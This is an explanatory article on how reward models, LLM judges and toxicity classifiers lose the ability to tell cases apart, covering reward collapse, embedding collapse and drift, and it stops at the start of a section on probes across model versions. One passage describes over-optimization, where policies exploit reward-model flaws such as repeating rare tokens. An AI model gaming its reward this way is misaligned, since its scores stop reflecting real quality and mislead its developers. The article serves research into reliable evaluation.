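# How reward models, LLM judges and classifiers lose the ability to tell cases apart

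## What it means for an evaluator to tell cases apart

A learned evaluator is a machine-learning model that outputs a score, a label or a preference about an input, usually text written by another model. AI developers use evaluators to train language models, compare models, choose the best of several answers and screen out dangerous requests. The main types are reward models, large language model (LLM) judges and classifiers, which differ mostly in what they output.

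### Reward models, judges and classifiers

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers usually build one out of a language model, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains. They take the vector that the language model computes at the last token of the text, called the final hidden state, and add a small linear layer that turns this vector into a score. The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person or another AI preferred. To get from preferences to scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It makes the chance that response i beats response j depend on their scores, rᵢ and rⱼ:

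P(i beats j) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of three points gives 0.95. Training minimizes −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is close to zero when the preferred response scores much higher than the rejected one and large when it scores lower. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change the probabilities. A reward of 8 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the rewards of other responses.

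An LLM judge is a language model that developers prompt, or sometimes train, to rate or compare outputs. In one influential prompt, written for the chat benchmark MT-Bench, the judge receives a question and two answers and is told to produce a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or a tie. Other judges rate one answer at a time, typically from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10. Some use a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, and mark each one as met or not met. In all these formats, the judge produces its verdict as text and has only a handful of possible verdicts, whereas a reward model's score can take any value.

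Classifiers output the probability that an input belongs to some category, and a threshold turns that probability into a decision. Safety classifiers such as Llama Guard and WildGuard check prompts and responses for harmful content, and Lambert gives them as examples of the filters in chat applications. The types of evaluator overlap. An "outcome reward model", for example, works like a classifier, since it outputs the probability that a solution ends in a correct answer.

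### How a policy learns from scores

Researchers use the term "policy" for the language model being trained. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the evaluator scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers often add a penalty that grows as the policy moves further from the original model.

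A popular algorithm for this, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares several responses to the same prompt. Each response i in the group gets an "advantage", which sets the direction and size of its push:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If four responses have rewards of 9, 9, 8 and 6, their advantages are about 0.8, 0.8, 0 and −1.6, so the update makes the first two more likely and the last one less likely. If all four have the same reward, whether 9 or 2, their advantages are all zero and the reward contributes no gradient. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) describes this for problems that every sample solves or every sample fails.

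Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it magnifies trivial differences in reward, even those that are pure noise. Rewards of 8.01, 8.01, 8.00 and 7.98 produce the same advantages as 9, 9, 8 and 6. The evaluator therefore has to put responses to the same prompt in the right order, and a high average score does not help.

### Discrimination

Statisticians who test medical risk models call the ability to tell cases apart "discrimination". *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the extent to which a model gives higher probabilities to people who have a condition than to people who do not. For an evaluator, discrimination is how well its scores separate the cases it is meant to separate, whether those scores are high or low overall.

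The usual measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative case, with a tie counting as half. Perfect separation gives 1 and random guessing gives 0.5.

Suppose a judge rates six answers out of 10. Three good answers receive 9, 9 and 8, and three bad answers receive 9, 8 and 7. That makes nine good–bad pairs:

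| | Bad answer, score 9 | Bad answer, score 8 | Bad answer, score 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer, score 9 | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| Good answer, score 9 | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| Good answer, score 8 | 0 | ½ | 1 |

The entries add up to 6.5, so the AUC is 6.5/9, or 0.72. If a new version of the judge gives all six answers a 9, all nine pairs become ties and the AUC falls to 4.5/9, or 0.5. But the mean score rises from 8.3 to 9, so anyone who tracks only the mean will think the answers have improved.

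The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not their values. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model with an AUC of 0.91 that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, but doctors who relied on the new numbers would withhold advanced surgery from women who almost certainly had cancer. They also argue that there is no AUC above which a model counts as useful, because usefulness depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake.

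A judge can separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well across a whole dataset just by giving high scores to answers on easy questions and low scores to answers on hard ones. But it may do no better than chance when comparing several answers to the same question, which is the only comparison GRPO makes.

### Calibration, agreement and consistency

People often judge an evaluator by three other properties instead of discrimination, but an evaluator can have any of them and still be unable to tell cases apart.

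Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A model can discriminate well and still be badly calibrated. *A clinician's guide for developing a prediction model* gives the example of a model that predicts risks of 7% and 1% for two patients whose actual risks are 70% and 10%. The model ranks the patients correctly but greatly underestimates both risks. Conversely, if 10% of all messages are harmful, a classifier that outputs 10% for every message is right on average but cannot tell harmful messages from harmless ones.

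Agreement is the share of cases in which the evaluator's verdict matches a human label, and lopsided data inflate it. If 95 of 100 messages are harmless, a classifier that labels everything harmless agrees with the humans 95% of the time. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns of the same inflation in comparisons between safety judges. Cohen's kappa corrects for this inflation. It is (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement that chance alone would produce. Kappa is zero for the classifier that labels everything harmless.

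Correcting an agreement rate for chance can lower it substantially. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and found that "85% agreement" on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Chance probably does not explain the whole drop, because 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 if there were two equally common outcomes, and the raw figure excludes pairs that people had called ties. Still, a headline agreement rate is weaker evidence that a judge can tell cases apart than it seems.

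An evaluator can be consistent, giving the same verdict when asked again, without being able to tell cases apart. One that always answers "8" is perfectly consistent and useless. Norman and colleagues point out that the same is true of a judge that always prefers whichever answer comes first. Real judges have this problem to a lesser degree. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B both had test–retest reliability of at least 0.95, but their choices also depended on position. The researchers showed each pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose the first position half the time. The two models' rates differed from half by 12.5 and 19.2 percentage points.

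One judge can be more consistent than another and still agree less with human ratings. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small models rated each response three times. LLaMA-3-8B had an exact consistency of 97.3% and Qwen2.5-7B of 92.3%, but LLaMA's ratings followed human ratings less closely. On mathematics, LLaMA's correlation with human ratings was 0.03, compared with 0.51 for Qwen. Judges can also be consistent individually but disagree with each other. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that judges agreed with themselves 86% of the time and with each other 76% of the time.

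Internal consistency, a statistic psychologists use to check whether the items of a test vary together, can also mislead. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-item checklists. The internal consistency of its marks was 0.522, and that of the correct marks was 0.523. In a simulation that held the judge's error rate fixed, Zhu moved the figure from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing only how much the answers varied in quality. Internal consistency therefore depends at least as much on the set of answers as on the judge. Zhu argues that learning about the judge itself requires either trusted labels or a range of differently worded prompts.

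### Where a distinction can be lost

An evaluator turns a text into an internal representation and then into an output, which is used to order cases. A distinction between cases can be lost at any of these steps, and the remedy depends on which step it was lost at.

A language model represents text internally as vectors of numbers. If a good answer and a bad answer end up with the same vector, every later layer receives the same input and must produce the same score. Changing the scale or the wording of the verdict does not help. In practice, the vectors are seldom identical, but they can be so close that later layers cannot reliably tell them apart.

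A wrong verdict does not prove that an evaluator has lost the ability to tell cases apart. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) studied 50 judges on LLMBar, a benchmark with an adversarial part in which the more polished answer is the worse one. The judges' verdicts matched the human labels only 45.6% of the time, even after averaging over both answer orders. Without changing the judges, they then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on human labels. The probe matched the labels 84.6% of the time.

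Much of that gain may come from surface features such as length. On this benchmark, always choosing the shorter answer scores 79.9%. When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe's score fell to 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. So the activations held some information about quality that the verdicts did not reflect, though the experiment does not show whether the judges used it at all. The probe also had no advantage on two tasks in which judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric.

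The output scale can be too coarse to show a difference that exists inside the model. Suppose a judge assigns one response a 60% probability of an "8" and a 40% probability of a "9", and assigns another response 60% for "8" and 40% for "7". If the judge writes its most likely score, both responses get an 8. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, gives 8.4 and 7.6.

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, measured how often this kind of rounding matters. They asked judges to rate responses one at a time and compared the ratings with GPT-4's preferences between the same responses. On a 1–5 scale, Llama 3 70B gave the preferred response the higher score in 50.1% of pairs. Counting ties as correct raised that to 92.6%, so 42.5% of pairs were tied. The probability-weighted scores described above matched or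 beat ordinary ratings for most of the models, so some of the detail lost to rounding could be recovered.

A reward model can rank every response correctly even if its scores all lie between 8.01 and 8.05, so a narrow range of scores is not a fault in itself. A judge restricted to whole numbers can't do this, because in so narrow a range it would have to give every response the same score. Judges given the same scale may also use different parts of it. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes two judges on a five-point scale, one that uses all five values and one that never scores below 3.

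Scores can be well spread out and still rank cases in an order unrelated to quality. Suppose the labels on the six answers are swapped, so that the good ones hold 9, 8 and 7 and the bad ones 9, 9 and 8. The mean, spread and histogram stay the same, but the AUC drops from 0.72 to 0.28, which is worse than guessing. Detecting this requires comparing the scores with cases whose quality is already known. A milder form can occur when a judge responds to length or style instead of the property it is supposed to grade. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires a valid judge to keep its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant quality alone and to change it when an edit alters that quality.

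Some ties are correct. Two answers that both read "Paris" deserve the same score, and so do two different essays of equal merit. If a policy solves an easy sum eight times out of eight, eight equal rewards are accurate, and the policy has nothing to learn from that prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula does not treat a tie as a separate outcome. It can express one only as an even chance of either response winning, because the two probabilities it assigns to a pair always add up to 1. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adapts preference training to allow for ties. A high tie rate does not by itself show that an evaluator is failing, but it is a reason to check how often the evaluator ties pairs that are known to differ.

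### Optimization pressure and distribution shift

An evaluator may pass its tests when it is new and fail later. One cause is optimization pressure, which arises whenever a training run or a search through many candidate answers selects for high scores. Because the score is only a proxy for quality, some responses score highest because they are good and others because the evaluator overrates them. Harder selection turns up more of the overrated ones. Lambert mentions policies that repeat rare tokens because the reward model happens to score them well. He connects the problem to Goodhart's law, commonly put as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

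Over-optimization occurs when the score keeps rising while true quality falls. It differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimized policy earns higher scores even on new prompts, and the problem is what the score measures.

The other cause is distribution shift, which means that the inputs in use differ from those on which developers trained or tested the evaluator. *Model-Based ROC Curve*, a paper on medical risk models, separates two ways this changes discrimination. The mix of cases may be different, or the model may be less valid for the new cases. Both happen to evaluators. A judge that does well on a test set full of gross errors will have a lower AUC on subtle ones, even though the judge itself hasn't changed. A reward model trained on finished answers can give unpredictable scores to answers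 cut off by a length limit, which Lambert lists as a known way for training to go wrong.

The two causes often occur together, because a policy in training keeps changing the responses that its evaluator has to score. It is then hard to tell which cause weakened the evaluator. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats benchmark scores and reward signals as proxies under much the same pressure, but cautions that a symptom alone does not identify its mechanism.

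Some losses have neither cause and are present before anyone optimizes against the evaluator. A judge with a five-point scale will give many ordinary answers the same score. A judge whose rubric omits an important flaw will pass answers that have it. A reward model can learn a distorted scale from its training objective.

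## A ranking loss that gives every prompt the same spread of rewards

A reward model's scores should reflect whether a prompt has right and wrong answers. Answers to "What is the capital of New Zealand?" should score either high or low, while short stories about a best friend should fall along a continuous range. Song, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models*, found that under the usual training objective, a reward model that completely fits its training rankings gives both kinds of prompt the same distribution of scores. They called this reward collapse and derived it mathematically before observing it in an experiment.

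### Why the prompt drops out

Suppose a person ranks n responses to a prompt from best to worst, and the reward model gives them scores r₁ to rₙ, each between 0 and 1. Training looks for the scores that

maximize Σ U(rᵢ − rⱼ) over all pairs with i < j

Here the utility U is an increasing function of the better response's reward minus the worse one's. If U(x) = log σ(x), maximizing this sum is the same as minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss. OpenAI used a scaled version of that utility for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human rankings.

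The full objective adds up these sums over all prompts. A sufficiently flexible network can fit each prompt's ranking without doing worse on the others, so it maximizes each sum separately. Each sum depends only on the responses' ranks, not on the prompt or the text of the responses, so the maximization problem is the same for every prompt with n ranked responses. These prompts therefore all end up with the same n scores and differ only in which response gets which score.

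The underlying trouble is that a ranking records that Wellington beats Auckland, and that one story beats another, but not by how much.

A 2025 revision of the paper extends the result to models that only come close to the maximum. If U is strongly concave, meaning its slope falls at no less than some fixed rate, the scores for each prompt must be close to the shared solution plus a constant that can differ between prompts. Average scores can therefore differ between prompts, but the gaps between responses to the same prompt are nearly the same for every prompt.

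### The shared scores

With U(x) = x, the utility of a pair is the lead. For four responses, the six leads add up to 3r₁ + r₂ − r₃ − 3r₄, which is largest when the scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Raising the second-best response's score widens its lead over two responses and narrows only the best response's lead over it, so the total grows until the top two tie and the model can no longer tell them apart.

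With U(x) = log x, a tie has a utility of minus infinity, so no two responses can get the same score. For three responses, the best gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The middle score r₂ then maximizes log(1 − r₂) + log r₂, which gives r₂ = 0.5. The scores are 1, 0.5 and 0 even if the top two answers are equally correct.

Solving the same problem for four responses gives these scores:

| Utility U(x) | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
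|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| log σ(x) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| log σ(4x) | 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| log x | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0 |
| −1/x | 1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 |

When scores must lie between 0 and 1, the Bradley–Terry utility, log σ(x), gives the top two of four responses the same score, as the linear utility does. Multiplying the score difference x by 4, as Song and colleagues did in their experiments, gives those two responses different scores.

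The distortion is easiest to see when most of the answers are right. For example, of eight answers about New Zealand's capital, seven might name Wellington in different words and one might name Auckland. Someone ranking all eight will put the seven right answers in a more or less arbitrary order. Under the log utility, the eight scores are 1, 0.94, 0.80, 0.60, 0.40, 0.20, 0.06 and 0. The right answers cover almost the whole scale, and the last of them is only 0.06 above the wrong one. The AUC is still a perfect 1, so a test of ranking accuracy would not reveal the problem. Under the linear utility, three of the right answers get 0, the same as the wrong one, and the AUC falls to 0.79.

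Picking the highest-scoring answer would still work in both cases, but training a policy on the scores would work less well. If GRPO used the eight log-utility scores, it would give the wrong answer an advantage of −1.4 and the lowest-scoring right answer −1.2. The update would discourage both almost equally, although only one is wrong.

Song and colleagues also give the distributions that the scores approach as the number of responses grows. For U(x) = x^γ, with γ between 0 and 1, the limit is the Beta((1−γ)/2, (1−γ)/2) distribution, which is symmetric and concentrates near 0 and 1, more sharply as γ approaches 1. For U(x) = −x^(−γ), the limit is Beta((1+γ)/2, (1+γ)/2), with U(x) = log x used for γ = 0. Under log x, about 20% of responses score above 0.9 and another 20% score below 0.1. For this second family, the distribution flattens as γ rises and is uniform at γ = 1. The uniform case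 corresponds to a one-dimensional Thomson problem, in which electrons on a line repel one another and spread out evenly.

The log-sigmoid utility, log σ(x), has a finite slope at 0, so it permits ties. Let κ be its slope at 0 divided by its slope at 1, which is about 1.86. In the limit, at least 1/(κ + 1) of the responses, or about 35%, score exactly 1, and at least as many score exactly 0.

All of these distributions are symmetric about 0.5, so a prompt whose responses are almost all good gets as many low scores as one whose responses are almost all bad.

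### The experiments and the remedy

Song and colleagues tested the prediction on artificial data in which the longer response was always the better one. Public preference datasets were unsuitable because their rankings are noisy and most have only a few responses per prompt, often just two. They took questions from LongForm, a dataset with long answers, and cut each answer to eight different lengths. The lengths ranged fairly evenly from 10 to 80 words for "open-ended" questions, but clustered around 30 and 60 words for "concrete" ones, to imitate bad and good answers. A phrase in the prompt, such as "Write either a short answer or a long answer", indicated the question type.

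The researchers then trained DeBERTa V3, a small language model, on 8,192 of these questions. With a fixed utility, the scores for the two types of question gradually converged to the same distribution. The utility x split the scores into high and low for both types, and −1/x spread them evenly for both. With log σ(4x), the top two responses tied at 1 and the bottom two at 0, as the theory predicts for eight responses. The same patterns appeared on 16 test questions, although the theorem covers only the training data.

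The remedy is to let the utility function depend on the prompt. Using x for the concrete questions and −1/x for the open-ended ones made the two reward distributions separate during training. The open-ended questions got evenly spread scores and the concrete ones got high or low scores, on both training and test questions.

This works only if someone knows which type each prompt is. Song and colleagues assigned the types themselves in their experiment, and they leave how to choose the utility for real prompts to future work. The method also fixes the shape of the reward distribution regardless of how many answers are right. With x as the utility, half of the responses to a concrete question get 1 and half get 0, so the three Wellington answers that fall in the lower half would still tie with Auckland. Song and colleagues also suggest, but do not test, having people rank only the acceptable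 responses and leave the others unranked, which would help more here.

A simpler option is to stop training before the scores converge. Song and colleagues object that the stopping point is somewhat arbitrary and that the model might not yet have learned other important features. They call their method superior to early stopping but report no experiment comparing the two. They also did not train a policy on either kind of reward model, so the effect on a finished language model is unknown.

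### Whether ordinary reward models collapse

The theorem describes a model that has fitted its rankings almost perfectly, and developers usually stop training well before that point. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) cites OpenAI's finding that a reward model's loss on test data can get worse after one epoch (one pass through the training data). *A Long Way to Go* (2023), which examines how rewards depend on length, trained its reward models until their accuracy on held-out data stopped rising, usually after one or two epochs.

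Longer training has since become more common. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 reward models for one, two or three epochs. They list the best model for each of 18 combinations of starting model and data, and eight of these were trained for two epochs.

The number of epochs is a poor guide to how close a model is to collapse, though. Song and colleagues' DeBERTa model collapsed after roughly one epoch, but each question supplied 28 pairs, so the model compared every response with seven others in that time. It also had to learn only that longer responses are better, and real preferences are much harder to fit. The 2025 revision adds an experiment on real StackExchange questions, but it used only 128 prompts and ran for ten epochs, which makes a close fit far easier than in ordinary training.

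The theorem also requires bounded scores. Song and colleagues added a sigmoid function to the end of their model to keep its scores between 0 and 1, whereas an ordinary reward model can output any number. Without bounds, the Bradley–Terry loss on a consistent ranking has no minimum, because widening every gap always lowers it further.

Zhu and colleagues show where this can lead with an example of three options. Option 1 has a true reward of 1 and the other two have 0. The data compare options 1 and 2 a thousand times, but options 1 and 3 only once. Whichever option wins that single comparison, a fully trained model puts an infinite gap between the two. Option 3 wins it 27% of the time, and a policy trained on the scores then settles on an option with a true reward of 0. They propose replacing each recorded preference, epoch by epoch, with a probability that moves toward the model's own prediction,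 so that rarely compared pairs have little influence. They mention reward collapse as related work but do not test for it. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, attribute poor performance on unfamiliar inputs to a different effect of Bradley–Terry training, which is that hidden states vary widely in size.

Disagreement between the people who rank responses counteracts collapse. If many people compare two equally good answers, each answer wins about half the time, and the best-fitting scores are nearly equal. Song and colleagues prove more generally that responses of similar quality get similar scores when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the utility function U is strongly concave. Their result assumes enough comparisons to show how often each response wins. With only one comparison of one pair, any increasing utility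 function gives the winner 1 and the loser 0, however slight the preference.

No later study appears to have tested directly for reward collapse in the kind of reward model that developers deploy, but there is some indirect evidence. *Poolwise* (2026) compared the average scores that recent reward models give to different prompts. Across prompts, these averages correlated with average human ratings at 0.40 to 0.58 on HelpSteer, a dataset of rated responses, and at 0.08 to 0.24 on Reddit posts. If the models had collapsed as the 2023 theorem describes, every prompt would have the same average, and the averages could not correlate with human ratings. But the 2025 version allows averages to differ, so these figures do not rule out the collapse it describes.

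A more relevant test is the Ties subset of RewardBench 2, which has 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The score depends partly on whether every correct answer beats every incorrect one, and partly on whether the margin between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. The eight log-utility scores for New Zealand's capital would fail the second requirement, with a margin of 0.06 and a spread of 0.94.

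Many reward models do much better than that. The 18 that Malik and colleagues list, all trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, scored between 49.1 and 88.3 out of 100 on Ties. The high scores are hard to reconcile with full collapse, at least on short factual questions. The low scores may have causes other than collapse, since a model also loses points for ranking a wrong answer above a right one. Training data made a large difference. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 62.4 with one preference dataset, 56.0 with another and 87.6 with the two combined.

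## Embeddings that no longer separate the classes

Reward collapse distorts an evaluator's scores, but a distinction can also disappear earlier, in the embeddings, which are the vectors a model uses to represent its inputs. In embedding collapse, training draws the embeddings of different inputs together until later layers cannot separate them. In embedding drift, a model update moves the embeddings while the classifier that uses them stays fixed. Retraining the classifier repairs drift as long as the new embeddings still preserve the distinction, but it cannot repair collapse because the embeddings have lost that information.

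### Complete and dimensional collapse

*iQRL* (Scannell, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2024), a paper on training agents to control simulated robots, defines two degrees of collapse. In complete collapse, the model gives every input the same vector, so any classifier built on these embeddings has an AUC of 0.5. In dimensional collapse, the vectors still differ but fill fewer dimensions than are available. For example, 1,000-dimensional embeddings might all lie close to a single plane.

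Effective rank measures how many dimensions the embeddings really use. There are several versions, which give different numbers but often rise and fall together. Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, stack the embeddings of many inputs into a matrix, one row per input, and compute its singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …, which measure how far the embeddings extend along perpendicular directions. The effective rank is the smallest k for which

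(s₁² + … + s_k²) / (sum of all sᵢ²) > 0.99

If the singular values are 10, 5, 0.5 and 0.2, the first direction accounts for 80% of the sum of squares and the first two for 99.8%, so the effective rank is 2.

Embeddings can have a low rank and still separate the classes. Scannell and colleagues point out that developers often want a compact representation, and a toxicity classifier needs only one direction if that direction separates toxic comments from harmless ones. A high rank doesn't guarantee separation, because the difference between the classes may lie in the 1% that the measure leaves out, so checking whether the classes are still separable requires labelled examples.

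Moalla and colleagues observed severe collapse in agents they trained to play Atari games and control simulated robots. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which developers also use to train language models. The effective rank of the policy network's last hidden layer fell in five of six Atari games. In the worst cases, every neuron in that layer was inactive, so the agent chose among its actions with the same probabilities in every situation. A reward model with an inactive last hidden layer would similarly give every response the same score.

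### How ambiguous examples pull the classes together

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, trace collapse to examples that fit no single class. In the classification setup they study, one network embeds each image as a vector, another embeds each label, and training reduces the squared distance between each image's vector and its label's vector. The networks can reach zero loss by giving every image and label the same vector, which makes the classes indistinguishable. Collapse can also be partial, with only two labels merging.

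Training runs on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, moved toward this solution. Accuracy on the training images rose quickly and then declined, although the loss kept falling. Meanwhile, the smallest distance between any two label embeddings shrank.

To find the cause, Yao and colleagues removed the networks and let the embeddings move freely. Each class i has a label embedding vᵢ and N samples. If every sample belongs to exactly one class, each class's samples and label embedding meet near the samples' average starting position. The classes stay apart because they don't influence one another.

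This changes when a fraction r of the samples are "frustrated", meaning that the model cannot match them consistently to one class. Mislabelled data or a network that is too simple can cause this. The minimal model represents such samples by pairing each of them with every label at once. A frustrated sample comes to rest at the average of all the labels, v̄, while an ordinary sample comes to rest on its own label. Each label comes to rest at the average of the samples paired with it:

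vᵢ = (1 − r)vᵢ + r v̄

If r is greater than zero, this equation holds only when vᵢ = v̄ for every class, so all the labels must coincide.

Suppose two labels start at +1 and −1, each with its ordinary samples, and 19% of the samples are frustrated and sit at 0. The samples paired with the first label average 0.81, so the label moves there. Its ordinary samples follow it to 0.81, which lowers the average to 0.66, and the label moves again. The second label moves from −1 toward 0 in the same way, until both labels reach 0. In the actual model, these movements happen at the same time.

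If samples approach their labels at a rate γ, the labels approach one another at a rate of about rγ, where r is the fraction of frustrated samples. When r is 5%, the labels collapse about 20 times more slowly than the model fits the samples, which would explain why accuracy first rises and then falls.

### Stop-gradient and the projection head

Self-supervised methods, which learn embeddings without human labels, carry the same risk because they also bring pairs of embeddings together. To avoid it, some explicitly push apart the embeddings of different inputs. Others, such as SimSiam, rely on two additions that Yao and colleagues tested in the minimal model.

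A projection head is an extra learned layer, here a matrix W, that transforms one embedding before the loss compares it with the other. Stop-gradient treats the other embedding as a constant during the update, so only the transformed side changes to bring the two closer. The loss applies the projection and stop-gradient from samples to labels and from labels to samples.

The projection head alone does not help. Yao and colleagues prove that, if W does not erase any direction completely, training without stop-gradient can converge only to a point where all the labels coincide, no matter how small the fraction of frustrated samples is. With stop-gradient, W can absorb the pull of those samples.

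In the earlier example, suppose W multiplies by 0.9, with the ordinary samples at +1 and −1, the labels at +0.9 and −0.9, and the frustrated samples at 0. W then maps each ordinary sample to its label, since 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and each label to the average of its samples, since 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The embeddings can therefore stay where they are, with the labels 1.8 apart. In general, W has to scale the separating direction by √(1 − r), and the labels still merge along other directions.

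In a single 200-epoch MNIST run with both additions, training accuracy levelled off at a high value and the smallest distance between labels stopped shrinking. Yao and colleagues warn that random fluctuations can still cause collapse, especially in long runs.

A linear model trained on artificial data with a known share r of corrupted examples approached an accuracy of 1 − r, the best expected, when it used stop-gradient and a projection head. Without them, the distance between the embeddings of different labels shrank even when no examples were corrupted. The model could lower its loss by shrinking all its embeddings together, which barely affects its decisions. A shrinking distance is therefore evidence of collapse only if it shrinks relative to the spread of the embeddings.

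In the minimal model, the samples of each class shrink to a point, whereas real samples form a cluster with some width. Accuracy in the model therefore hardly changes until the labels practically coincide, so the model cannot predict how fast accuracy declines in real training. It also omits momentum, weight decay (a common penalty on large weights) and the randomness of training on small batches.

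The largest limitation in applying this mechanism to evaluators is that it depends on labels that can change during training. An ordinary toxicity classifier has fixed targets of 0 and 1, so it can't reach a low loss by giving every input the same embedding. A reward model can't either, because giving both responses in every pair the same score produces a Bradley–Terry loss of log 2, or about 0.69, per pair, which is no better than guessing. The mechanism is more relevant to evaluators that take their embeddings from a model trained by matching pairs.

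### A toxicity classifier under simulated drift

Developers may train a small safety classifier on a language model's embeddings and keep using it when they update the language model. The update can change the embeddings after the classifier has passed its tests, a problem known as embedding drift. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) concluded in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* that even tiny changes in the embeddings can make such a classifier no better than guessing.

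Researchers took 10,000 comments, half toxic and half harmless, from Civil Comments, a collection of news-site comments that crowdworkers rated for toxicity. They used two Qwen language models to turn each comment into an embedding, a vector that they scaled to length 1. They trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on 7,000 of the comments. It had an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90 on 2,000 test comments. They then added noise to the test embeddings to imitate a model update, rescaled them to length 1 and applied the same classifier.

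With noise of size σ = 0.01, the AUC fell by less than 5%. At σ = 0.028 the AUC was 0.4975, and it stayed near 0.5 as the noise increased. Accuracy fell to 51.7%, but the classifier's mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. Of its wrong verdicts, 72% had a confidence above 0.8. Verdicts with a stated confidence of 90% were right 56% of the time.

Noise in the embeddings can make a classifier wrong without making it less confident, because confidence depends on how far the score is from zero. A toxicity classifier computes a score w·z + b from a comment's embedding z, calls the comment toxic if the score is positive, and converts the score to a probability with the sigmoid function. Noise ε in the embedding changes the score to w·z + b + w·ε. If a toxic comment has a score of +2, the classifier is 88% confident that it is toxic. If w·ε is −4, the score becomes −2, and the classifier is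 88% confident that the comment is harmless. Random noise like this flips many verdicts without pulling the scores toward zero, so developers who monitor only average confidence could easily miss the failure.

### Problems with the simulation

This account of confidence is sound, but the simulation is weak evidence about real updates. The noise was much larger than Sahoo and colleagues say. They describe σ = 0.02 as a turn of about 1 degree, but σ is the typical size of the noise in each coordinate, and the embeddings have 896 coordinates. The noise vector's length is therefore about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6. In so many dimensions, random noise is almost perpendicular to the original vector, which has length 1, so it turns that vector by about 31 degrees.

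Sahoo and colleagues also tried shifting every embedding in one fixed direction, and a form of rotation. Their formulas imply very different turns for the same σ:

| Simulated drift | Turn at σ = 0.02 | Turn at σ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate random noise for each comment | 31° | 77° |
| The same shift for every comment | 1° | 9° |
| Rotation | 2° | 14° |

They report that all three reduced the AUC to between about 0.46 and 0.52 at the largest magnitude. This is very hard to explain for the fixed shift, because adding the same vector to every embedding adds the same amount to every score, which leaves the order of the comments, and so the AUC, unchanged. Rescaling to length 1 should change the order only slightly, because it divides all the embeddings by nearly the same number. The fall to chance suggests an error in how the experiment was processed or reported, although the published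 description does not reveal one.

Their explanation for the random-noise result does not work either. They estimate that at σ = 0.02 the squared score is 2.79 times the noise variance, and they treat a ratio of about 3 as the point where classification fails. But at a ratio of 2.79, noise would flip only about 5% of verdicts.

A more likely cause is that the classifier rescales each coordinate by how much it varies between comments. In a vector of length 1 with 896 coordinates, a typical coordinate is about 0.033 in size and may vary much less than that between comments. Noise of 0.02 can then be as large as the differences the classifier relies on.

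Adding separate noise to each comment's embedding is also a poor way to simulate a model update. When developers change a model's weights, the new weights apply to every comment, so the embeddings of similar comments tend to move in similar ways, and a new classifier can learn how they moved. Random noise changes each embedding independently and permanently destroys some of the information, so it resembles collapse more than drift. In an appendix, Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may behave differently, and they list the size of drift in production as unknown.

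They further conclude that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, makes toxic content harder to separate. Two measures of class separation were 19% and 26% lower for the instruction-tuned model than for the base model. However, the tuned model had 4 billion parameters and the base model had 0.6 billion, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of tuning.

### Probes carried across real model versions

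Later studies applied fixed linear probes to models that developers had actually changed. These probes are the same kind of classifier as the one in the simulation, but they usually read activations from a middle layer.

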